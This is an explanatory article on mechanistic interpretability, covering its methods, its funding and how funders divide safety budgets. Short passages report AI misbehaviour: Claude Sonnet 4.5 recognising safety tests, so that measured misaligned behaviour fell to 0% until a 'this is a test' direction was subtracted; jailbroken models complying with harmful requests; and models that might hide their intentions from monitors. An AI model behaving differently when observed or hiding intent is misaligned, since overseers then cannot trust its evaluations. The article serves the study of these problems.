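# Funding and returns of mechanistic interpretability research

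## What mechanistic interpretability is and what a return on it would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the representations and computations inside it. Chris Olah coined the name in 2020, when he and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI were publishing studies of image-recognition networks. Researchers have since moved on to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI companies, foundations, governments and venture investors fund the research. Many researchers in the field hope that understanding how an AI system works will help people stop it from doing serious harm, but even those who share this hope disagree about how much of a limited safety budget the research deserves.

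That disagreement is partly about evidence and partly the result of two loosely defined words. People differ on what counts as "interpretability", and "return" can mean a better theory, a profitable product or a smaller risk of catastrophe.

### Why nobody can read a trained network like a program

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so anyone who wants to know why a program rejected a loan application can look for the line responsible. Nobody writes the rules of a language model. Instead, engineers choose a flexible mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it an enormous amount of text. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that the output would have been slightly better. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared this process to evolution in an interview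 on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Small, blind improvements, repeated trillions of times, build something intricate that need not be intelligible.

Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every parameter and every activation (the intermediate numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output), but nothing labels what these numbers mean. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared their task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison makes the task sound a little easier than it is, because a network never had source code to recover, and its computation may not divide into parts that a person would find natural.

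### Features, circuits and the main tools

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally. The colour blue might be one. In the simplest case, a single neuron would be active on the word "blue" and inactive otherwise, and researchers have found some neurons like this. More often, one neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers therefore tend to look for a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. On this view, which fits some concepts well and others badly, an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum of such patterns, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on the given input.

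Representing features as directions may also explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Two neurons can represent three features if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. The features then interfere with each other, because a feature present at strength 1 also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions. These errors do little damage if the features seldom occur together. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and neurons can respond to unrelated features without it.

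A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for separating the features packed together in a model's activations. Researchers record the activations on a large body of text, then train a small second network to rebuild each one from a long list of candidate features, with a penalty for using many at once. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a candidate is most active and guesses what it represents. Researchers have used SAEs to find, for example, features that track whether a model has stored any facts about the person or thing a sentence mentions.

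A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which lets a language model predict B after the text ABABA. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) records at each position which letter came just before. At the final A, another head uses these records to find an earlier position that followed an A, and copies the B there into the prediction. Researchers can test this explanation by switching the heads off and checking whether the prediction fails.

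A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. To build a probe for harmful requests, they run the model on prompts that ask for help with a crime and some that don't, save the activations, and fit the probe's weights to best separate the two groups. Nanda's team tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. The models often complied, but their activations still indicated that the request was harmful. A probe adds so little computation that a company could run one on every query.

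*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations while it runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, describes a case from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's standard tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a pattern for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team thought it possible but unlikely that the subtraction itself caused some of the misaligned behaviour.

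### A disputed boundary

Whether a probe counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on how the term is used. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses. The narrowest requires research to identify causal mechanisms inside the network. A broader technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are social. One covers any work by a particular research community, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about AI risk, and the other covers all interpretability research.

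Barez and colleagues take a position near the strict end. They require work on internals together with an intervention that tests a causal claim, so a plain probe doesn't count until someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter still. An explanation qualifies only if it concerns the model itself rather than the larger system around it, refers to things that really exist in the model, traces causes and could be shown false. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues count probes among the field's methods. Google DeepMind's team defines the field by purpose. It counts the use of internals as mechanistic interpretability only when the aim is explanation, and treats other uses, such as monitoring or control, as a neighbouring activity.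 That rule excludes the Sonnet 4.5 result, which the team admires.

Estimates of spending on mechanistic interpretability depend on how the term is defined. If a company pays ten engineers to run probes on live traffic, their salaries count only under a broad definition. Some categories are broader still. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a language model to sort safety papers into eight clusters, one of which, "Interpretability and Transparency", could cover anything that makes AI systems more understandable or accountable. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that grants and excitement drew established language researchers to call their work mechanistic. If so, growth in the use of the label overstates growth in the work.

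The definition of the field also determines which successes count. Language researchers were training probes by 2016, four years before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", so it is far from obvious that a good probe in 2026 is a return on money that funders gave for circuits and SAEs. A fair estimate of the return has to use the same definition for spending and successes. Counting the spending on every SAE but leaving probes out of the successes makes the return look poor, and doing the reverse makes it look excellent.

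### What else the money could buy

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts a project as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Several programmes besides mechanistic interpretability meet this criterion and compete for the same funds.

- Behavioural evaluation measures what a model does, through question sets, simulated tasks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
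- Safety training changes the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.
- Monitoring of written reasoning means reading the working that many models write out before they answer; the subtitle of Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, calls this opportunity "new and fragile".
- AI control designs safeguards meant to hold even against a model that works to defeat them, a problem that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists under monitoring and intervention.
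- Theory looks for mathematical accounts of learning and goals that would apply to systems nobody has built yet.
- Technical governance builds the means to check and enforce rules, such as activity logs and records of where a model and its data came from.

Evaluation and the monitoring of written reasoning are behavioural methods because they use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. The programmes compete for people as well as money. Nanda himself co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

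### Returns at the margin

The *average return* on interpretability research is its total benefit so far divided by the total spent, and it measures whether the research has been worthwhile. A funder deciding whether to give more needs the *marginal return*, the benefit of the next unit of money. The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a programme has spent $100 million and prevented 1,000 expected deaths, so its average return is ten lives saved per million dollars. The easy work is done, and the next $10 million would save 20 more lives, a marginal return of two per million.

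Whether to spend that $10 million depends on two further quantities, so even a programme with excellent average results can be the wrong place for the next grant. *Opportunity cost* is the benefit that the same money or people would have produced in their best alternative use. If spending $10 million on evaluations would save 50 lives, those 50 lives are the opportunity cost of funding interpretability. *Additionality* is the share of a grant's results that would not have happened without it. If an AI company would have hired half of the researchers anyway and set them to the same work, only about 10 of the 20 lives saved are due to the grant. The estimate of 50 lives for evaluations needs the same adjustment before the two options are compared.

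Google DeepMind's team reasoned in this way when it cut back its research on SAEs. The team still thought SAEs were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. Researchers can judge a new method similarly by comparing it with a *baseline*, a simpler or cheaper method tried on the same task. The new method's benefit is what it adds to the baseline's result. For example, if a person reading the model's answers would have caught a fault in an afternoon, the benefit of finding it with an SAE is the afternoon of work saved.

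*Absorptive capacity* is how much more money a field can use before its marginal return falls sharply. It is limited by the supply of experienced supervisors, computing power and access to the most advanced models. Small grants can also have low returns, because some work yields little until spending passes a threshold. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate whether solving a research area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Mechanistic reasoning about models rated high on the first question and low on the second, and *Expert Survey* infers that it probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. This is weak evidence about interpretability, because only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part and some areas drew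 three or four ratings. Still, the result shows why a claim about marginal return should state how much extra funding it assumes.

### Three kinds of return

The *scientific* return on interpretability is better explanations. A good test of an explanation is whether it predicts what happens when someone changes the network or the prompt. Easier measures can mislead. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and some of its designs reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Afterwards, the team could not say what a smaller but still substantial error implied about how well anyone understood the model.

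The *commercial* return consists of products, revenue and savings. Nanda pointed out that a monitor that doubled the cost of running Google's Gemini models would double the budget Google needs to run them, so a cheap probe is worth money to the company even if it never catches a serious problem. An investor in a start-up that sells debugging tools can make a good profit without any change in the risk from advanced AI.

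The *safety* return is a reduction in the likelihood or severity of harm. It is the hardest of the three returns to observe, and it can't be inferred from a project's aims. Barez and colleagues note that many interpretability studies rest on the largely untested assumption that understanding a system makes it safer. A finding can reduce harm only if someone trains, releases, monitors or withdraws a model differently because of it. The return can also be negative. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the AI safety community opposed publishing interpretability results, arguing that the results would help developers build dangerous capabilities sooner.

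A study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, shows how far the three can diverge. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues found chess problems that the program could solve and grandmasters could not. They extracted a strategic concept behind its moves from the network and used exercises to teach it to the grandmasters, who included former world champions. Nanda knew of no other case in which researchers had drawn superhuman knowledge out of a network and passed it on to people. The study was a remarkable scientific return but had no safety return, since the chess program threatened nobody and no decision about a dangerous system changed. The method might someday recover knowledge from a more dangerous system, but that benefit would depend on further work, with its own costs and chance of failure, so it shouldn't be credited in full to the chess study before it exists. The Sonnet 4.5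 case is nearly the opposite, because Anthropic's researchers repaired a safety test while understanding very little of what was going on inside the model.

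## Who pays for the research and how much

AI companies and venture investors pay for most mechanistic interpretability research, while foundations and governments cover a smaller part. No AI company appears to publish a budget for it, so any annual total is an estimate based on headcounts, pay and guesses about computing costs. A cautious estimate for 2025 is about $40 million to $220 million. The range is wide largely because outsiders know little about who does what inside the companies.

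### How many people do the work

The most detailed public headcount, a September 2025 census of AI safety organisations, found about 600 full-time-equivalent workers (FTEs) in technical AI safety research and about 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. The same compiler had estimated 300 technical FTEs in 2022, and a model fitted to the data at that time projected 484 for 2025. Either the field grew faster than projected or the second search was more thorough.

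The compiler gave each organisation a single research category. The ten labelled "interpretability" have 122 full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs), about a fifth of the 620 on the technical list. Anthropic accounts for 40 of them and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, for 29. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has 15, and David Bau's group at Northeastern University has 12. None of the other six has more than eight. By the same count, organisations specialising in evaluations have 100 FTEs, half of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and those specialising in AI control have 11.

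Giving each organisation one label works badly for the large AI companies. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are labelled interpretability researchers, although the company also does other kinds of safety research. Google DeepMind's 30 are all labelled "miscellaneous", even though Neel Nanda's team is there, and OpenAI's 15 are all labelled language-model safety. Anthropic's label inflates the interpretability figure and the other two deflate it, and public information doesn't show which effect is larger. The team sizes are also an outsider's estimates, and the companies may count their own staff quite differently.

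To build the list, the compiler searched for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated their staff numbers. The list contains some errors, such as Apart Research appearing twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. An academic who works on technical safety raised the more serious objection that the census counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses university researchers who do the same work without the label. The census also includes some staff at safety organisations who do other things. A researcher at one centre on the non-technical list thought that only about a quarter of its 25 FTEs belonged there. The academic expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount, and the compiler agreed that many contributors were missing.

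The undercount is probably worse for interpretability than for most safety research, because a doctoral student can study the circuits of a small, publicly available model without joining a safety organisation or thinking of the work as safety research.

A second source groups researchers by agenda instead of by employer. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs work on pragmatic interpretability, which tackles concrete safety problems with whatever methods of examining a model's internals prove useful. The estimate is rough, and the people listed under the agenda include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom can be working on it full time. The wider review puts more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" on iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model's behaviour by training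 it on its outputs. Most of those people work in the AI companies' own training teams.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the census, which counted only 620 technical FTEs in the whole field. The most likely explanation is that the census leaves out most of the engineers who train commercial models to behave well. If 500 of these engineers should be counted and none already are, interpretability's share of technical safety staff falls from about 20% to about 11%.

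The review also lists the papers and posts each agenda produced during the year. The larger interpretability agendas appear here alongside some of their competitors.

| Agenda | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | |
| Sparse coding (SAEs and related tools) | 44 |
| Reverse engineering (circuits) | 33 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 |
| Learning dynamics | 14 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 13 |
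| Data attribution | 12 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts (mostly probes) | 11 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training) | 9 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |
| **Other safety research** | |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 |
| AI control | 22 |
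| Monitoring of written reasoning | 17 |
| Debate between AI systems | 6 |

Interpretability, including its smaller agendas, has about 200 outputs, roughly a quarter of the 800 or so links in the review. Evaluations and red-teaming together have about 180. The table doesn't reliably show how researchers divide their labour, though. Pragmatic interpretability has only three outputs for its 30 to 60 FTEs, and one of them, a paper on auditing models for hidden objectives, has 35 authors. The agendas also overlap, since a paper that uses a probe to catch lies could be listed in at least three rows.

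The reviewers described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the work they reviewed, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A researcher whose agenda they covered pointed out that three of its papers were listed with working links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model. Such mistakes matter less for counts than for content, but they are a reason to trust the table only for large differences.

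### Venture capital

Public figures suggest that most venture money for interpretability has gone to Goodfire, which raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Menlo Ventures led the 2025 round, which came less than a year after the company was founded, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. B Capital led the 2026 round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the investors. Torrence's Bloomberg report, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, gives a total of $209 million, close to the $207 million sum of the three rounds.

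Anthropic also invested in Goodfire's 2025 round. Amodei explained the investment by calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable (Verdict, *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*). The technology news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic invested only $1 million, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. That would pay two or three industry researchers for a year. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, but it adds very little to the field's funding compared with the cost of Anthropic's own team.

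A good deal of Goodfire's $209 million pays for product development and biology, so counting the whole sum as spending on AI safety would overstate that spending. The company sells a platform that customers use to debug, reshape and monitor their models. It also looks for scientific knowledge inside models trained on biological data, and reports finding a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease this way. Goodfire says it continues to invest in basic interpretability research, and some of its commercial tools may turn out to matter for safety.

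A company's valuation is an even worse measure of research spending, because it is the price investors put on the company rather than money the company can spend. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with the start-up several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The two sides reached no deal. IT之家 added that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation, which is good evidence of commercial demand. But if the sale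 had gone through, the $5 billion would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders, and the research budget might have risen or fallen.

OpenAI has signed agreements with Goodfire, Transluce and two evaluation organisations, Apollo Research and METR, which will assess its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it finds. It is hard to put a monetary value on arrangements like this one. Outside researchers seldom get to study an unreleased model while it trains, and that access could be worth more to them than a large grant.

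Investors have put much less into other AI safety start-ups than into Goodfire. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of how the field's research directions began and grew, counts about $268 million of venture equity in safety start-ups of every kind. If that sum includes all of Goodfire's rounds, Goodfire received 78% of it. Two other interpretability start-ups on the census list are Tilde, which had five full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, and Guide Labs, which had four.

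### Foundations

Foundations give far less to interpretability than investors do, and their individual grants are easier to trace than their total giving. Coefficient Giving has long been the main philanthropic funder of AI safety. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and under that name it recommended a grant of $562,128 over two years to Northeastern University for David Bau's research on interpreting language models. That is about $281,000 a year, or roughly $23,000 for each of the 12 full-time equivalents in Bau's group in 2025. Even if the group was half that size when the grant began, other sources must have paid for much of its work.

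Some grants are smaller still. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals, paid Logan Smith a stipend of $40,000 every six months for two years, about $160,000 in all. Smith and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions in language models, and Anthropic later published similar work that attracted far more attention. The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper.

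*A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that all interpretability grants total roughly $1 million, and calculates that the subject gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as that funding would predict. The grant figure is almost certainly too low, though the mismatch may be real. Bau's grant and Smith's stipend would account for nearly three quarters of the total. Foundations also support organisations that do interpretability alongside other research, and a search for grants labelled "interpretability" would miss that money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports the funding of one such organisation, a non-profit that also works on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attack) and red-teaming. If FAR.AI spent even a tenth of its $30 million on interpretability, that would be three times the *Genealogy* total.

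One tally of Open Philanthropy's public grant database found that spending on technical safety other than evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks took about two thirds of the 2024 total, largely because the foundation had invited proposals for tests of language models. Interpretability shared the remaining third with control, robustness, theory and the training of new researchers. These figures are rough, because the tally took only a few hours and the 2024 figure was a projection. The fall may also have been temporary, since by early 2025 the foundation was again inviting proposals in a range of technical areas through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which took applications until April 15, 2025.

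### Governments

Governments became a larger source of AI safety funding than philanthropy around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which cites national institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as the US National Science Foundation and the European Union. That comparison covers AI safety as a whole, and interpretability's share of the public money may differ from its share of the philanthropic money.

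The best-documented public programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The institute started it with more than £15 million and raised the total to £27 million (about $35 million) when it announced the first 60 grants. If those grants use the whole fund, they average £450,000 per project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get computing resources.

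Interpretability probably gets less than half of this money. The research Business Today describes covers economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and the theory of computation. If interpretability received a quarter, about its share of the links in the Shallow Review, it would get less than £7 million over the life of the grants.

The £27 million includes private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026). Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt co-founded. Anthropic funds interpretability through its own team and its stake in Goodfire, and perhaps also through this government programme. Adding the totals for companies,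 investors, foundations and governments could therefore count the same money twice.

Governments also employ researchers directly. The census lists 50 technical FTEs at the AI Security Institute and classifies them all as evaluators, though some of their work may be on model internals.

### Does interpretability take 40% of safety funding?

The claim that interpretability receives more than 40% of all AI safety funding has no known primary source, and no public data set on safety spending reproduces it. The share depends heavily on which funders are counted. Goodfire alone may have received 78% of the venture capital in safety start-ups, while interpretability organisations employ about 20% of the technical staff in the census, or about 11% if the companies' training teams are included. The share of philanthropic grants looks lower than either, although the records are poor.

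Adding up venture rounds and the best-known company teams could easily give a figure of 40% or more. That figure is of little use to a foundation deciding on its next grant, because most of the money came from investors who expected a profit and would not otherwise have paid for evaluations or AI control.

### A low and a high estimate

Annual spending can be estimated from the census. Of the 122 interpretability FTEs, 78 work at companies (Anthropic, Goodfire, Tilde and Guide Labs) and 44 at universities and non-profits. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research Allocation Model* puts pay at $350,000 to $600,000 for a safety researcher in industry and $120,000 to $180,000 for an assistant professor. It gives no source for these ranges, so they are treated here as assumptions. Applying the professors' range to everyone outside the companies is also crude, since doctoral students cost less and experienced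 engineers at non-profits cost more.

The low case uses the census headcount unchanged and the bottom of each pay range, then adds 25% for computing and all other costs. The high case doubles the headcount and uses the top of each pay range, then doubles the resulting wage bill to cover computing and all other costs.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at companies | 78 | 156 |
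| Pay for each | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| Researchers elsewhere | 44 | 88 |
| Pay for each | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Total pay | $33 million | $109 million |
| Computing and other costs | $8 million | $109 million |
| **Annual total** | **$41 million** | **$219 million** |

Doubling the headcount is a rough adjustment, made because the census leaves out Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's interpretability researchers, most university groups and anyone Goodfire hired after September 2025. The regional figures in the EA Crux Project model also add up to 1,450–1,950 safety researchers worldwide, more than twice the census total, though they are no more reliable than the pay figures.

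The allowance for computing is the weakest part of the calculation. Training sparse autoencoders on a company's largest model can require far more hardware than fitting a probe, which needs very little, and the companies don't publish what their teams use. Top salaries could also raise the high case. In the same model, senior researchers at the leading companies earn $600,000 to more than $2 million, and paying ten people $2 million instead of $600,000 would add $14 million to the wage bill. A strict definition of the field would lower both cases.

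Even the high estimate is about 0.03% of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, estimates worldwide interpretability funding at $50 million to $100 million a year, which is within the range. The estimate adds little independent support because the evidence listed with it is Goodfire's 2025 funding round and the existence of teams at the large AI companies.

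The low case implies that Goodfire spends about $13 million a year. If the company spends the $150 million from its latest round, raised in February 2026, evenly over three years, it will spend $50 million a year, which would raise the low-case total to about $78 million. The bottom of the range therefore fits 2025 better than 2026, unless Goodfire is saving most of the money or spending it on sales and biology. A reasonable guess for total spending in 2026 is around $100 million, but it could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

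## How funders divide a limited budget among safety research programmes

A funder gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar given to each programme does the same amount of good. This rule is hard to apply because it depends on how much harm each programme would prevent at different levels of funding, and nobody knows that for any kind of AI safety research. Funders instead rely on rough scores, outside reviewers and the judgement of their own staff.

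### Equal returns on the last dollar

Suppose the last million dollars spent on evaluations prevented more harm than the last million spent on interpretability. Moving a million from interpretability to evaluations would then prevent more harm. Further transfers would also help until the two marginal returns were equal or interpretability had no money left. Let *B*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) be the benefit of programme *i* when its total funding is *x*ᵢ. Under the best division of a fixed total, every funded programme has the same marginal return, *B*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ, and a programme whose first dollar would yield less than λ gets nothing.

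In a hypothetical example, programme M yields 12·ln(*x*) units of benefit from total funding of *x* million dollars, and programme E yields 4·ln(*x*) from the same amount. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as *x* grows, and each doubling of a programme's funding adds the same benefit, about 8.3 units for M and 2.8 for E. M currently receives $120 million and E receives $20 million.

The next dollar should go to E, even though M has produced more benefit so far (about 57 units against 12). A programme that yields *a*·ln(*x*) has a marginal return of *a*/*x*, which is 4/20 = 0.20 units per extra million for E and 12/120 = 0.10 for M.

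If a funder has 60 million to add, the best split is 30 million each, because E's return falls as it grows. That brings M to 150 million and E to 50 million, and both marginal returns to 0.08. The extra benefit is 6.3 units, compared with 5.5 from giving everything to E and 4.9 from giving everything to M.

All of this depends on M's coefficient, the 12 in 12·ln(*x*).

| M's coefficient | M's marginal return now | New money to M | New money to E |
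|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 30 | 30 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 51 | 9 |

If the coefficient is 6, E should get all 60 million, at which point its return falls to M's 0.05. If the coefficient is 24, M should get about 51 million. Quadrupling the coefficient therefore raises M's share of the new money from zero to 86%. Nobody can estimate the coefficient for real interpretability research to within a factor of four, because that would require estimating how likely a catastrophe is, how much a given level of understanding would lower the chance, and how fast research produces understanding.

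A wrong estimate does less harm than the table might suggest. If M's true coefficient is 12, a funder who believes it is 6 and gives everything to E loses 13% of the achievable benefit, and one who believes it is 24 loses 10%. Larger errors do more harm. If the true coefficient is only 1.2, splitting the money evenly yields 29% less than giving it all to E. An unsure funder who settles for a middling split can take some comfort from this example, but only to the extent that real programmes follow a logarithmic curve, which the example assumes for convenience.

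### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few grantmakers write down a curve. A common shortcut is to judge a problem by its importance (how much good it would do to solve it), its tractability (how much of it extra work would solve) and its neglectedness (how little money it already gets). Multiplied together, the three give the marginal return:

benefit per extra dollar = (benefit ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in funding) × (percentage increase in funding ÷ extra dollar)

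In the example, suppose that solving M's problem completely would be worth 120 units, and that 1% more funding would solve 0.1% of it. That extra 1% would yield 0.12 units and cost $1.2 million, or 0.10 units per million dollars. Suppose E's problem is worth 40 units and is just as tractable. An extra 1% for E would yield only 0.04 units, but it would cost $0.2 million, or 0.20 units per million dollars. E's marginal return is twice M's because E is six times as neglected and a third as important.

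Neglectedness is difficult to measure for interpretability, even though it only requires adding up what people already spend. A cautious estimate for 2025 runs from about $40 million to $220 million. With a coefficient of 12, the marginal return would be 0.30 at the bottom of that range and about 0.05 at the top. A funder comparing it with E's 0.20 would choose interpretability at the low spending estimate and E at the high one, even with the same view of the research.

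Low total funding for a field can also be misleading, because people may have looked at the field and found nothing useful to do. Conversely, an investment in a debugging product probably leaves most of the research that matters to a safety funder undone, so counting it in full makes interpretability look less neglected than it is.

### Where the simple rule fails

The example treats each programme's benefit as independent of the others, but safeguards can fail together. Suppose a company has two tests, each of which misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of dangerous models pass both tests, but if both tests miss the same models, 10% do. In the second case, adding a third test that misses half of all dangerous models, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the 10% to 5%. Adding one that misses the same 10% as the first two would catch no more dangerous models, yet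 a funder who scored the tests one at a time would choose it because it is more accurate on its own. Behavioural evaluations and the monitoring of written reasoning could both miss a model that had learned to hide its intentions in everything it wrote, so a weaker method that examined internals might still deserve some money.

Programmes can also make each other more useful. Open Philanthropy (2025), in its guide to research areas for applicants, noted that a method using only a model's inputs and outputs may beat one using only its internals, but that combining the two might beat either alone. Similarly, an AI control system can use probes from interpretability research to monitor a model that its developers don't trust. Better probes would raise the return on control research, and more control research would create more uses for probes, so the return on each programme would depend on how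 much funding the other receives.

Some projects produce nothing until they are complete. If a research team needs $20 million for staff and computing power before it can test its idea, the marginal return on the first million is zero, and a funder that judges each million separately would never start funding the project. It makes more sense to compare the project's whole benefit with the best alternative use of all $20 million. Equalising marginal returns across programmes does not guarantee the best division here, because that rule assumes that each programme's best opportunities come first.

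Projects with a small chance of a large benefit are hard to judge by their results. A project with a 2% chance of preventing 1,000 units of harm prevents 20 units on average, twice as much as a project certain to prevent 10. The rule handles such projects if "benefit" means expected benefit, but it doesn't provide evidence of their chances of success. A funder who backs 30 of them, each with an independent 2% chance, will more likely than not see no successes, just as if every project had been hopeless. Funding in stages can help when early results are informative, but for some of these projects they aren't.

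### What specialists thought in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues attempted a direct comparison by surveying experts. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, and described the survey as the first to rank such a broad set by expert judgement. Most of the people they invited had written papers that the team chose as examples of each area. Fifty-three people took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their background were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or at non-profits.

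Respondents chose broad categories in which they had expertise, then rated areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability with an extra $10 million over two years. The importance question defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, which left 76.

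The interpretability areas are spread over most of the ranking. The table sets them beside some of their competitors.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 3–4 |
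| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Changing training to make models interpretable | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.20 | 5 |
| Debate between AI systems | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't say) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
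| Developmental interpretability (how internals change in training) | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 | 7–8 |
| Interpretability foundations (how models encode concepts) | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 7–8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The specialists thought much more highly of testing and using interpretability methods than of the reverse engineering for which the field is best known. They reached this view months before Google DeepMind's team published its case for a more pragmatic approach. Yet work on sparse autoencoders and circuits produced more papers and posts in 2025 than any other kind of interpretability work. Both facts are consistent with diminishing returns, since another $10 million may add little if many people already work on circuits, even when the subject is worth studying.

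Feature and circuit analysis had the second-highest disagreement among raters of any area. The published mean and variance imply that at least two of its seven raters gave it 5 for importance and at least one gave it 1. A funder could reasonably conclude that the field is a gamble, or that the raters had different ideas of what it was for. By contrast, validating and applying interpretability methods was among the five areas with the most agreement.

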